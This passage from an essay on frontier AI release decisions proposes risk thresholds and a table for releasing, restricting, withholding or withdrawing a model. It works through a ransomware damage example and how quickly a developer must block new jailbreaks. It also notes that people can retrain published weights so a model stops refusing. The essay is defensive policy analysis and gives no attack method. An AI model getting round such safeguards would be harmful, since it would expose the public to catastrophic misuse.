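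The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that another OpenAI document defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition covers the size of a disaster, but not how likely one must be before the company holds a model back.

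A developer should set that limit before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that its product meets. With a limit in place, the conditions could look like this.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The expected harm and the high end of the estimate are below the limit, adaptive attackers have tested the final version, and the developer can stop a new attack before anyone is likely to do serious harm with it |
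| Restrict to vetted users | The risk is too high with public access but below the limit with identity checks and closer monitoring |
| Withhold the capability | A single success could be catastrophic, and the developer can't show that it would stop an attacker in time |
| Withdraw after release | A working attack gives serious help, other people have it or could soon find it, and no narrower measure will contain it in time |
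| Bring back | The fix works on new variants and against new attackers, and the estimate is below the limit again |

Suppose the limit for the ransomware example is $100 million a year. The middle estimate of $60 million is below that, but the average of $1.6 billion is far above it, so the developer shouldn't release the model to everyone. If vetting reduces the number of capable attackers from 200 to five and changes nothing else, the average falls to $40 million and the high end to about $100 million. Releasing the model only to vetted users would then barely meet the limit.

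The benefits matter too. If the same model would help hospitals prevent $5 billion in damage, refusing to release it would do more harm than good on average. The developer would then have reason to look for a way to give access to hospitals but not to attackers.

After release, the right response to a new jailbreak often depends on whether the developer can block it before attackers can use it to cause harm. If attackers would need at least 60 days to complete a harmful project with the jailbreak, and the developer can block it in ten, the developer can keep the product running while it works on the fix. If attackers would need only two days, the developer should switch off the affected feature at once, or the whole model if that isn't enough. The developer should decide beforehand who may give this order, because a company has strong commercial reasons to wait for more evidence.

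Developers can also slow down before they release a product. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards are ready. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

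All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, account limits or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't recall or fix those copies. In the ransomware example, if every attempt gets past the safeguards and nobody stops an attack in time, the middle estimate rises from $60 million to $2.4 billion a year. A developer should therefore judge a downloadable model by what people could do with it without any safeguards, including years later with better tools.
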